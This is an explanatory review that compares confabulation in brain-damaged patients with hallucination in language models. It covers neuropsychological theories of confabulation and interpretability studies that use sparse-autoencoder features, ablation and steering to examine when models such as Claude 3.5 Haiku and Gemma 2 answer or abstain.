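# Human confabulation after brain damage and ablation studies of hallucination in language models

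## Confabulation, hallucination and learning from damage

Confabulation is the sincere report of a false memory, usually after brain damage. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce fluent false statements, which computer scientists call hallucinations. Researchers study both partly by looking at what goes wrong when a piece of the system is missing or disabled, then inferring what that piece normally does.

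Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital because an aneurysm had burst on her anterior communicating artery, a small vessel at the base of the frontal lobes. She believed she was on the clinic's staff and kept walking out of her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. Another patient, a young lawyer with encephalitis, searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her. Their surroundings should have made it clear to both women that they were not at work, but neither was lying. Schnider traces most such false ideas to real experiences, chiefly habits, and the psychiatrist had spent her career seeing patients.

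In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They ran it as a base model, without the dialogue format in which it normally answers as an assistant, so that it only continued the text it was given. The text was "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name about which the model had no information. It continued with pickleball and a short description of the game. In the training data, a sentence with that beginning usually goes on to name a sport, and with no facts about Batkin any plausible sport will do. When the researchers put the question in dialogue format, the model produced an apology and a statement that there was no definitive record of such a sports figure. This is knowledge abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as distinct from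 refusing a harmful request. Developers instil it through fine-tuning, which follows the main training.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Confabulating patients are typically sure of what they say and hard to talk out of it. Clinicians classify these false reports mainly by what triggers them. Provoked confabulations are responses to questions or memory tests, and are common in people with amnesia or dementia. Spontaneous confabulations occur without a prompt and are rarer. The psychiatrist had a severe form called behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, in which patients act on their false ideas, justify the actions with stories, have amnesia, and are confused about the time, the place and their situation.

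Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, divide confabulations more finely, into four types. Besides the behaviourally spontaneous type, they list simple intrusions in memory tests, momentary false statements in conversation, and fantastic confabulations with no basis in reality, such as the belief that the hospital is an art exhibition. To find patients for a trial, they used a structured interview of 60 questions. Some have ordinary answers, such as what the patient ate last night. For others, the right response is "I don't know". These include what the patient did on 13 March 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (none was held that year), and what the non-word "adikapo" means. Of 24 patients who confabulated spontaneously, two produced no momentary confabulations in this interview, so spontaneous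 confabulation usually occurs with the momentary form but can occur without it.

The Batkin completion is more like the patient who supplies a meaning for "adikapo" than like the psychiatrist. In both cases, the question called for an admission of ignorance but got a well-formed answer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this similarity to build test data by having people answer questions whose answers they do not know. Their responses keep the vocabulary of the subject but get the facts wrong. One response about Roth IRAs, a kind of American retirement account, includes a made-up flat 15% tax on withdrawals, described in correct financial language. However, a person who knowingly guesses lacks the conviction that makes confabulation a clinical problem.

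### Hallucination and missing knowledge

A hallucination is a fluent model output that is false, or that has no support in what the model knows or in the material a user has supplied. Here, "knows" means only that the model can reliably produce the correct facts. The definition covers summaries that contradict the source document, popular misconceptions repeated from the training data, and mistakes made partway through a calculation. These errors probably have different causes, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) argues that grouping them under one heading is unhelpful.

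The comparison with patients concerns a narrower kind of hallucination, in which the model lacks the relevant information and gives a false answer when abstaining would have been correct. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* connects this kind to training that rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention. It excludes cases where a model repeats a myth from its training data, because the model then builds its answer from a stored "fact" that is wrong.

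### The dispute over the word

Several psychiatrists and physicians would call these errors confabulations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made the case early in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and they argued that a language model has no sensory experiences. They thought confabulation, the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, more accurately describes text that a model builds from learned patterns and context. They granted that the word is less familiar. They also thought it doesn't suggest consciousness, which is doubtful because the clinical term describes someone who believes what they are saying.

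Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere. Smith and colleagues argue that the left hemisphere, which they describe as literal-minded and overconfident, then dominates. They compare current language models to this left hemisphere, and a human who checks the output to the missing right one. The clinical evidence for this picture is mixed. Most of the patients whom Triviño and colleagues recruited did have right-sided brain damage. But matching damage on the left often causes severe language disorders, which would exclude those patients from any study that relies on an interview. Schnider also places the critical damage, at least for the behaviourally spontaneous form of confabulation, in a much smaller area: the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or regions directly connected with it.

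The proposal has nonetheless had some success. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists "confabulation" among 12 risks of generative AI. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, also prefers the term because "hallucination" places the error in perception. However, *Confabulation* (2024) points out that both words are anthropomorphic terms borrowed from psychiatry, and reports a debate in medicine over whether the stigma attached to "hallucination" does more harm than the human associations of "confabulation".

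Computer scientists have since given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, when asked repeatedly about the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a confabulation in almost the opposite way, as an error that persists whatever one changes while the model is running. The pickleball answer seems to fail this second definition, because it gave way to an apology once the prompt format changed, but it fits the first well as a more or less random guess.

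de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer "confabulation" for language models, yet they make the most modest claim for it. The likeness, they argue, lies in observable behaviour: people and models both fill gaps with something coherent. They regard the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different, because a language model has no episodic memory (memory of events in one's own past) and no executive control. They also hold that models have little intrinsic monitoring, that is, little by way of a process that checks whether retrieved content is relevant, real or reliable before it is used. On that last point Lindsey and colleagues had reported evidence the other way, in the form of simple internal circuits that track the extent of the model's own knowledge. Behaviour alone cannot settle such a disagreement, and a vocabulary that calls both failures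 "confabulation" makes it harder to state. It is cleaner to keep "confabulation" for people and "hallucination" for models until somebody has compared the mechanisms.

### What researchers measure and edit inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between tokens (attention layers), and others process the information at a single token (MLP layers, short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each layer reads the vector and adds its own result to it:

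new vector = old vector + output of the layer

This running vector is the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than replace it, so what an early layer contributes stays available to every later layer unless another layer cancels it.

One can picture the residual stream vector *x* as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a direction as a line in that space. If *d* is a vector of length one along the line, the dot product *x·d* gives the position of *x* along it. That position can encode a property, such as whether a text is in French.

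Individual neurons, the elementary units of the MLP layers, are poor guides to such properties. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, most neurons take part in many seemingly unrelated functions, in part because models appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get round this. It re-expresses the model's activations, the numbers inside it at a given moment, as a weighted sum of directions:

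*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

The sum has many thousands of terms, called features, each with a direction *d* and a weight, or activation, *f*. Training penalises the SAE for using more than a few features at once, so nearly all the activations are zero for any given token. The sum never reproduces *x* exactly. Researchers read the passages on which a feature fires and label it with their interpretation, such as "Texas".

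Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for the computation of the MLP layers. Theirs had 30 million features, but the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the cases they present are successes from that quarter.

Features and directions become more useful when researchers change them. Steering adds a chosen direction *d* to the activations *x*, replacing *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the activity. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the component of *x* along it, which leaves *x* − (*x·d*)*d*. To ablate a feature, they can set its activation to zero or to its average. Lindsey and colleagues often went further than removal, inhibiting features by fixing them at a negative multiple of their original activation,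 which is outside the range of values they take on ordinary, unedited inputs.

In one of their experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Features for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital were all active. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model no longer named a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the answer became Sacramento. From these changes they concluded that the model first works out the state and then its capital, and also uses a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

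### From a deficit to a function

Neuropsychologists have long reasoned in the same way. When a part of the brain is damaged and a particular ability fails, they infer that the healthy part contributes to that ability. *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* (Medina and Fischer-Baum) describes the aim as using evidence from people with brain damage to learn how the normal cognitive system is organised. *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?* (Caramazza, 1992) calls the lesion a "biological manipulation", but it results from a stroke or an accident, so the investigator cannot choose where the damage falls and has to work out afterwards what the patient has lost. An interpretability researcher can choose which part of a model to ablate, undo the edit and repeat it on a thousand prompts.

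Schnider reasons from patients like the psychiatrist that the damaged region normally signals when a memory does not belong to the present. This inference assumes universality, meaning that the systems being compared are built alike. Here, it requires that her brain worked much as other people's do before the aneurysm burst. If her memory was already unusual, her symptoms may be little guide to how anybody else's brain works.

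The inference also depends on locality, the assumption that damage affects only the damaged component and leaves the others working as before. Without it, the false belief might come from disturbed memory areas some distance from the lesion rather than from the loss of a signal. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) argued that this assumption is probably not correct in general, because human information processing is graded, distributed and interactive, so a loss in one place alters what happens in others. She still used lesions to study the normal mind. She reinterpreted three well-known selective impairments without assuming locality, in knowledge of living things, shifting visual attention and conscious recognition of faces, and held that each then led to a more plausible account of the normal mind.

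Subtractivity is the assumption that the damaged system is the normal system minus a part. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, called it transparency and allowed only a "local" modification of the normal system. The psychologist Max Coltheart, who gave subtractivity its name, held that damage may delete components but cannot introduce new ones. If the psychiatrist's brain had developed some new way of handling memories after the injury, her behaviour would be evidence about that new arrangement. Subtractivity can hold even when locality fails. For example, if component B depends on a signal from component A, destroying A may make B behave quite differently although nothing new has been added.

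Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, give a slightly different list. They replace locality with two assumptions about modularity, that the mind consists of distinct components and that local damage can impair one and spare the rest. They note that brain imaging relies on most of the same assumptions, and that only subtractivity is specific to research on damaged brains. They also report that practitioners treat the assumptions pragmatically, as conditions the research needs in order to be possible, and take its success as the best evidence for them. This is reasonable when nobody recorded the patient's brain before the stroke, but a researcher who edits a network still has the undamaged system and can check what else the edit changed.

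Two separate questions follow. The first is whether a model whose abstention mechanism researchers have disabled fails in the same way as a confabulating patient, or only produces similar sentences. The second is whether inference from damage also works in networks, so that a change in output after an ablation shows what the ablated part does. Ablation could be an excellent guide to function in networks even if no network ever failed as the psychiatrist did. An edited model could also give answers much like hers when the edit had damaged something unrelated to monitoring.

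## What fails in patients who confabulate

Many patients with very severe amnesia never confabulate, so something besides memory loss must have gone wrong in those who do. Neuropsychologists disagree about what that is. We need to know what it is before we can judge whether a language model fails in the same way.

### Gaps in memory

The oldest explanation is that patients make things up to cover a gap in memory. Bonhoeffer and Pick, clinicians writing at the start of the twentieth century, thought that patients did this to avoid the embarrassment of not remembering. If so, confabulators should be unusually ready to answer questions about things that do not exist, because nobody has memories of them. Schnider (2003) describes a test in which patients were asked where Premola is, who Princess Lolita is and what a waterknube is. Spontaneous confabulators were no more inclined to answer than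 amnesic patients who did not confabulate.

*Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) reports on 29 amnesic patients in Geneva. Ten of them had behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, in which patients act on their false ideas. The researchers gave 25 of the patients a questionnaire with 15 real items, such as Prince Charles and the oboe, and 15 invented ones, such as Princess Lolita. Twenty patients never made up an answer, and the other five made up 15 in total, out of 375 opportunities. So a patient who is sure he has a plane to catch will often say "I don't know" when asked about Princess Lolita, as a healthy person would.

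Nahum and colleagues still considered gap-filling a possible cause of momentary confabulations, which come up in conversation. They measured these with a second, longer questionnaire about the patients' lives, their surroundings and general knowledge. Patients who made up more answers about non-existent things also gave more false answers on this questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. However, the individual scores show that this correlation depends heavily on a 34-year-old man who told stories of being a spy on a mission at the hospital and had the highest score on both questionnaires. Without him, the correlation among the remaining 14 patients who took both is only about 0.30. Gap-filling may explain some of what a few patients say, but it does not explain the disorder as a whole well.

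### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider thinks the psychiatrist had lost a signal that is part of a process Schnider calls reality filtering. He proposes that a healthy brain produces this signal before the person is aware of what a memory contains. Without it, whatever comes to mind feels as if it is about the present.

He and his colleagues tested the idea with a continuous recognition task. The subject watches a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and says for each one whether it has already appeared in the series. In the first run, the subject has seen none of the pictures before the series starts, so any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat, and familiarity alone is enough to answer correctly. This run measures how well people learn and recognise new material. Most amnesic patients do badly on it, whether or not they confabulate.

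After a break, which lasts up to an hour for patients, the subject sees the same pictures again in a different order. The subject is told to forget the earlier run and report only repeats within the current one. If a drawing of a teapot appeared in the first run, the right answer when it first appears in the second is still "no". Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity no longer separates repeats from first appearances. The subject has to sense whether the memory comes from the current run or the earlier one.

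Healthy people find this easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), 19 healthy adults correctly rejected 98% to 99% of first appearances in the first run and more than 96% in the second. Amnesic patients who do not confabulate also do about as well in the second run as in the first. Spontaneous confabulators get much worse, saying "yes" to more and more pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run. Schnider reports that in the original study, every spontaneous confabulator showed a larger rise in these false positives than any other amnesic patient or healthy subject.

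Nahum and colleagues express the rise as a score for temporal context confusion (TCC):

TCC = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁

Here FP is the number of false positives, H is the number of hits (repeats that the subject correctly reports), and the subscripts give the run. A patient with 30 hits in each run whose false positives rose from 3 to 18 would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. In the group's earlier studies, patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation scored 0.3 or more, and everyone else scored less. In the 2012 study, patients with this form of confabulation averaged 0.52, and the other amnesic patients averaged 0.18.

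A patient's score can rise because the patient fails to suppress old memories or because new events leave only faint traces. To separate these explanations, Schnider and a colleague used a version of the test with four runs, separated by breaks of 1, 5 and 30 minutes. Faint traces should reduce hits, while a failure to suppress old memories should increase false positives from one run to the next. Schnider reports a sharp increase in false positives and concludes that the filter works by exclusion.

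Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, was used to time the responses of healthy subjects. In the first run, their responses to new and repeated pictures diverged about 400–600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the second run, a difference emerged earlier, at 200–300 milliseconds. Pictures appearing for the first time in that run, which are the ones that confabulators get wrong, did not produce a negative potential over the front of the head that all the other pictures produced. Schnider infers that the brain sorts memories by relevance to the present before it recognises their content. That would help explain why patients are so hard to persuade, because an idea already feels current by the time they can reflect on it. But these recordings come from healthy people, and the absence of the signal in patients is an inference.

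Schnider thinks the filter uses a much older ability. Animals that have learned to expect a reward from a stimulus stop choosing that stimulus once the reward no longer comes, which psychologists call extinction. In monkeys, damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex impairs extinction, and many neurons there fire when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept going to look for the patients she expected, even though she never found them.

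Nahum and colleagues tested extinction by showing patients two faces and asking which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk normally stayed with the same face. After four to six correct choices, it failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation then chose the old face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. The groups also differed, though less sharply, in their errors on ordinary trials, so the confabulators may have had difficulty with more than extinction.

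Schnider contrasts his filter with "high-level monitoring", but the filter is itself an automatic, narrow form of monitoring. The evidence for it is strong in the patients he set out to explain. The recognition task separates these confabulating patients from equally amnesic ones, and those who later stopped confabulating also recovered on the task. The evidence that the filter explains confabulation in general is weaker. The would-be spy had a TCC score of 0.57, higher than the average for patients who acted on their false ideas, but he spent most of his time in his room and did not clearly act on his stories. Actively hallucinating schizophrenic patients also fail the task. The task succeeds partly because the researchers' definition of the disorder requires patients to be disoriented, and a test of whether memories belong to the present is likely to pick out such patients.

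### Searching memory and checking the result

Someone trying to recall a particular holiday has to search for it and may first retrieve a different one. In their strategic retrieval account, the psychologist Morris Moscovitch and his colleagues proposed that confabulation begins with such an error and persists because the patient fails to catch it. Unlike the check in Schnider's account, the one that fails here applies to the content of any memory, including facts and stories that are not from the patient's own past.

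In 2006, Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues made the main case for this account over Schnider's. One of their tasks required subjects to notice that a picture only resembled one they had seen before. To do this, subjects must check what the memory contains, because knowing when it was formed is not enough. In a second experiment, patients retold fairy tales and Bible stories. Gilboa's group had identified the confabulating patients by their inappropriate actions, and according to Nahum and colleagues, these patients gave more wrong details.

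Patients' errors in retelling stories are hard for the reality filter hypothesis to explain. Most people learned these stories in childhood, and telling Cinderella correctly does not require knowing what day it is or which memories are current. So a patient who puts the wrong event into the plot has not mistaken the past for the present. Gilboa's group also analysed the patients' lesions, and the results again separated temporal confusion from confabulation.

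In one reply, Schnider reports that when healthy people notice that a picture merely resembles an earlier one, the brain produces a signal in the same 200–300 millisecond window as the reality filter, but with the opposite polarity. He concludes that checking a memory's content is a separate process from checking whether it belongs to the present. This may well be true, but it does not explain the errors in the stories. He made a stronger objection in the 2003 review, before Gilboa's experiments, that theories of this type do not specify what criterion the brain uses to judge a retrieved memory, or why patients become confused about reality in particular.

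The Geneva questionnaires also bear on this dispute. If confabulators had a general problem with checking memories, they should also make more mistakes about general knowledge than other amnesic patients. Nahum and colleagues found a clear difference only for questions about the patients' own lives and present situation, where those with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation gave an average of 8.7 false answers and the others 4.5. For general knowledge, the averages were 1.3 and 0.5, not a significant difference. But only seven of the ten had taken this questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Short factual questions may also be too easy to bring out the problem, since they give a patient far fewer chances to go wrong than retelling a whole story does.

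### Sources and executive control

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues attribute confabulation to a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. For example, to know whether the door is locked, a person may need to distinguish a memory of locking it from a memory of intending to. Johnson and her colleagues argue that people judge this from the circumstances in which they acquired the memory, and that confabulators either stored those circumstances badly or cannot use them.

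Confabulating patients often have trouble identifying the sources of their memories, but so do some patients who have neither confabulation nor amnesia. Johnson's own group compared a confabulating patient with non-confabulating ones on source memory tasks and found no difference. Schnider suggests that source errors may be a result of confabulation rather than its cause. A patient who mistakes a passing thought for part of present reality and then stores it will later remember it as something that happened. Schnider notes that some confabulating patients remember living through events they have only talked about.

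Other researchers have proposed that confabulation requires both amnesia and impaired executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, direct their attention and hold back a response. In mixed groups of patients with brain damage, those with worse executive function tend to confabulate more, but this could be because larger injuries cause more of both problems. When Schnider and his colleagues compared spontaneous confabulators with equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate, common executive tests did not distinguish the two groups.

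Executive problems seem to matter more for false answers in conversation. Nahum and colleagues used the trail-making test, in which people connect numbers in order, then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed for the alternating part explained 70% of the variance in false answers on the long questionnaire. Neither this nor anything else the researchers measured explained intrusions, the false words patients produce when recalling a list. Schnider had earlier found that patients with more intrusions also recalled more correct words, as though trying harder also produced more errors. In the 2012 group, intrusions and correct recall were nearly uncorrelated.

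### Habits remembered as events

Patients who confabulate often answer a question about yesterday by describing what they usually do. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, take this as the central feature of confabulation. They define temporal consciousness as the awareness with which a person remembers a personal past, is oriented in the present and anticipates a personal future. They distinguish it from knowing impersonal facts, including facts about history or about what is likely to happen in the world. Normally, people use temporal consciousness to pick out unique events. In confabulators it still operates, but they take a habit or repeated experience for something that happened once, at a definite time.

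On this account most confabulations should sound ordinary, and in the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, less than 5% were bizarre or implausible. One woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1, told her doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Only her age, 67, shows that the story was false. Another patient, who was waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

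They support their account with results from 20 patients with various kinds of brain damage, who confabulated about the past, the present and the future. Theories that treat confabulation as a problem with recalling past events have trouble explaining this, though Schnider's filter can account for it because a plan can be out of date as easily as a memory. They also say that impersonal knowledge is usually relatively well preserved, and that their patients could, for example, suggest a likely medical breakthrough of the next ten years. Gilboa's finding about fairy tales and Bible stories is hard to reconcile with this, since those stories are also impersonal knowledge.

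Nahum and colleagues object that supporters of the temporal accounts have proposed no specific experiment to test them. Schnider's group found that patients who confuse reality have trouble telling apart overlapping intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds. But Schnider thinks it is unclear what this result means, because patients with damage to the basal ganglia or the cerebellum can have similar trouble with time without confusing reality.

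The two groups also disagree about the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is needed for forming new memories of events. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that confabulators always have at least part of it left, because otherwise there would be no temporal consciousness to distort. They cite a review of 79 cases in which no confabulator had hippocampal damage. Schnider replies that extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. Their positions may be closer than they sound, since even extensive damage can leave some working tissue. One confabulating patient with no hippocampus on either side would refute Dalla Barba and La Corte's model.

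### Motives, and whether patients are trying to remember

A newer account, related to gap-filling, is that patients misremember events as they would like them to have been. Fotopoulou and colleagues found that confabulations tend to be positive in content, and proposed that motivation biases what amnesic patients recall. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of theories, treats the early gap-filling models as outdated but notes that motivational models have regained some popularity.

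This can't be true of every confabulation. One of the Geneva patients believed that his wife and daughter had recently died and that he had to arrange their funeral, although both regularly visited him. Liverani and colleagues tested whether emotion affects the reality filter itself, using the recognition task with pleasant and neutral photographs. Healthy subjects were slightly less accurate with the pleasant ones, so the emotional content did affect them. But the filter's electrical signature appeared for both kinds of photograph, and its strength did not reliably differ between them.

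This shows only that pleasant material does not noticeably disturb the filter in healthy people. Seeing a photograph of a pretty landscape is very different from wishing to be well and back at work. Motivation could also act before the filter does, by influencing which memories come to mind, without affecting the filter itself. In that case it would help explain what patients confabulate about, but not why they believe it.

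All these accounts assume that the patient is trying to remember. *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?* (Jarrett, 2008) summarises a case that calls this into question. Gian Zannino and colleagues studied M.L., a 55-year-old woman who often confabulated after an aneurysm at the front of her brain. They compared her with five healthy people and with two patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate.

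M.L. confabulated as much on easy questions as on hard ones. When asked about her last journey by ship, she said she had boarded in inland Lyons and sailed to Great Britain. When asked what Baudelaire's sister did for a living, a question meant to be impossible, she answered "tailor". People in the comparison group said they did not know. If her problem lay in retrieving memories, harder questions should have produced more errors. She also made mistakes where there was nothing to remember. She added new features when copying a simple line drawing, and she gave the origins of words when asked to define them.

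Zannino and colleagues concluded that M.L. failed earlier, in choosing which mental process the task called for. She may have given an answer that suited the question without trying to recall the correct one. This would differ from the failure Schnider described, since no memory would have come up for a filter to check. But this is a single case, and M.L. was unlike most of the Geneva patients, who could say "I don't know" when asked about things that did not exist. Her confabulations and her mistakes in copying may also have been separate problems caused by one large injury.

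### How intact is the content?

Several of these theories could be summarized as "damaged monitoring despite intact content", meaning that the patient still has the memories but has lost the ability to check them. This description fits the material from which patients build their false reports well. Schnider notes that general knowledge and memories from long ago are typically preserved. A 58-year-old woman in his care thought that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was by then over 30. She did have a child, and she had once had a baby to feed.

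Nearly all confabulating patients are amnesic, including all 29 in the 2012 study, which accepted only amnesic patients. A patient who can't remember being admitted to hospital has less reason to doubt that she is at home. Schnider rejects weak new memories as the explanation for confabulation, partly because people with extremely severe amnesia do not normally confabulate. That shows that amnesia is not sufficient for confabulation, but it might still be necessary.

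His better argument is that some spontaneous confabulators do as well as healthy people on the first run of the recognition task, so they can store new information. Yet the same patients fail ordinary tests of delayed recall. Nahum and colleagues also found that delayed recall, unlike performance on the first run, distinguished patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation from the others. It improved the classification even after the researchers had taken errors on the disk task into account. "Intact content" therefore misdescribes most patients' memory for recent events. A weaker version still holds as a claim about the cause of confabulation, because loss of content does not explain why one amnesic patient confabulates and another does not.

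Many confabulations also combine real memories into something that never happened. Schnider describes a man with extremely severe spontaneous confabulation who put together elements from more than 25 years and remembered them as a single episode. Each element was plausible and could be traced to an actual event. A filter that failed to mark an old memory as out of date would let through a real episode from the wrong time, but would not by itself produce a new one. This is less of a problem for strategic retrieval, in which the search itself can bring up the wrong material. Such a case counts against the phrase only if "content" means whole episodes, since the individual facts and fragments may be undamaged.

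Research on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) gives the strongest reason to doubt that only the checking has failed. This region, at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes, includes part of the area Schnider considers critical. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews how patients with vmPFC damage remember their own lives. In one study, these patients chose a single moment from a past event and described it in as much detail as healthy people. In another, patients recounted whole events lasting minutes or hours, and they gave far less detail. Patients with hippocampal damage had difficulty even with a single moment.

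So the vmPFC patients seem to keep much of the detail but have trouble producing an extended event from it. In one study, researchers recorded 16 events as they happened and asked about them later, with a similar result. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer of the events than healthy people, but described those they did recall just as fully. McCormick and colleagues caution that firm conclusions about memory after vmPFC damage are hard to reach, because the lesions are rarely confined to the vmPFC and often cut its connections with other regions. They also selected studies by the location of the damage, so their findings are not specifically about people who confabulate.

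One proposed explanation involves schemas, which are general knowledge of how familiar kinds of situations usually go. The schema for a visit to the doctor includes a waiting room, an examination and perhaps a prescription. *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud* describes the view that the vmPFC activates the relevant schema and keeps it active to guide the collection of details, which the hippocampus then binds into a coherent event. The paper cites, among other evidence, a 2014 study by Ghosh, Moscovitch and colleagues of patients with vmPFC damage, in which those who confabulated also had difficulty using schemas.

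This finding counts more against the first half of the phrase than the second. The schemas may still be stored, so the content could be intact. But if the wrong schema is active, a person will assemble the wrong event before there is anything to check, so the failure begins in construction. Schemas may also be needed for the check itself, because noticing that a memory doesn't fit requires some idea of what would. If the psychiatrist's knowledge of life as a patient didn't come to mind, she would start from the pattern of a working day and would also lack what she needed to notice that it was the wrong one.

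## How a language model chooses between answering and abstaining

If a chat model names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name Michael Batkin's, something inside it must distinguish the two questions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) proposes that the model does this through a form of recognition. Some internal features respond to names the model has facts about, and others respond to names it has no facts about. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answers would be true. Ferrando and colleagues isolated single features and changed them to see whether the model would then answer or abstain.

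### Recognising a name

Nobody has a list of what a language model knows, so the researchers had to test for it. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They then had Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They used the versions with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), known as 2B and 9B.

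The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are approximate. A model may correctly guess a song's genre and year without having any information about the song, or have plenty of information about a film but none about the attributes tested.

For each SAE feature, they counted how often it was active at the last token of a name, where the model has just read the name in full. The separation score of an unknown-entity feature is

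*s* = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

where *f* is the fraction of names in each group on which the feature is active. A feature that fires on 450 of 500 unknown players and 50 of 500 known ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One that fires on every name scores 0. For a known-entity feature, the subtraction runs the other way.

A feature that scores high on players alone might be responding to something that correlates with obscurity in basketball, such as an old-fashioned first name. The researchers therefore scored every feature separately on players, films, songs and cities, and ranked the features by their lowest score, because few superficial properties would distinguish unknown from known entities in all four categories. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 on players, 0.8 on films and songs, and 0.1 on cities, while another scores 0.5 on all four. The first has the higher average, at 0.65, but the second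 ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.5. The researchers also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, and small changes to a name could affect which one fired. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fired on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity feature fired on more of the titles (53%) than the known-entity feature did (6%), but it missed almost half of them. Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.

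The features might instead track how predictable the text is, since the end of a famous name is easy to predict from its beginning. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the predictability of each token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both features fire on only about one token in 200. A feature that is nearly always zero cannot correlate strongly with predictability across all tokens, even if it tracks predictability on the names themselves.

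### Steering between answers and abstentions

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the causal tests used the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to abstain where appropriate. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted abstentions by searching the replies for stock phrases about missing information. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction.

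With the unknown-entity direction added, Gemma 2 2B abstained on nearly all the questions about each of the four types of entity. It also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. With the known-entity direction added, it abstained slightly less often than with neither direction added, and in one example it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. Because any sufficiently large change to a model's activations might change what it does, these results were compared with the average for ten random features added at the same layer and strength.

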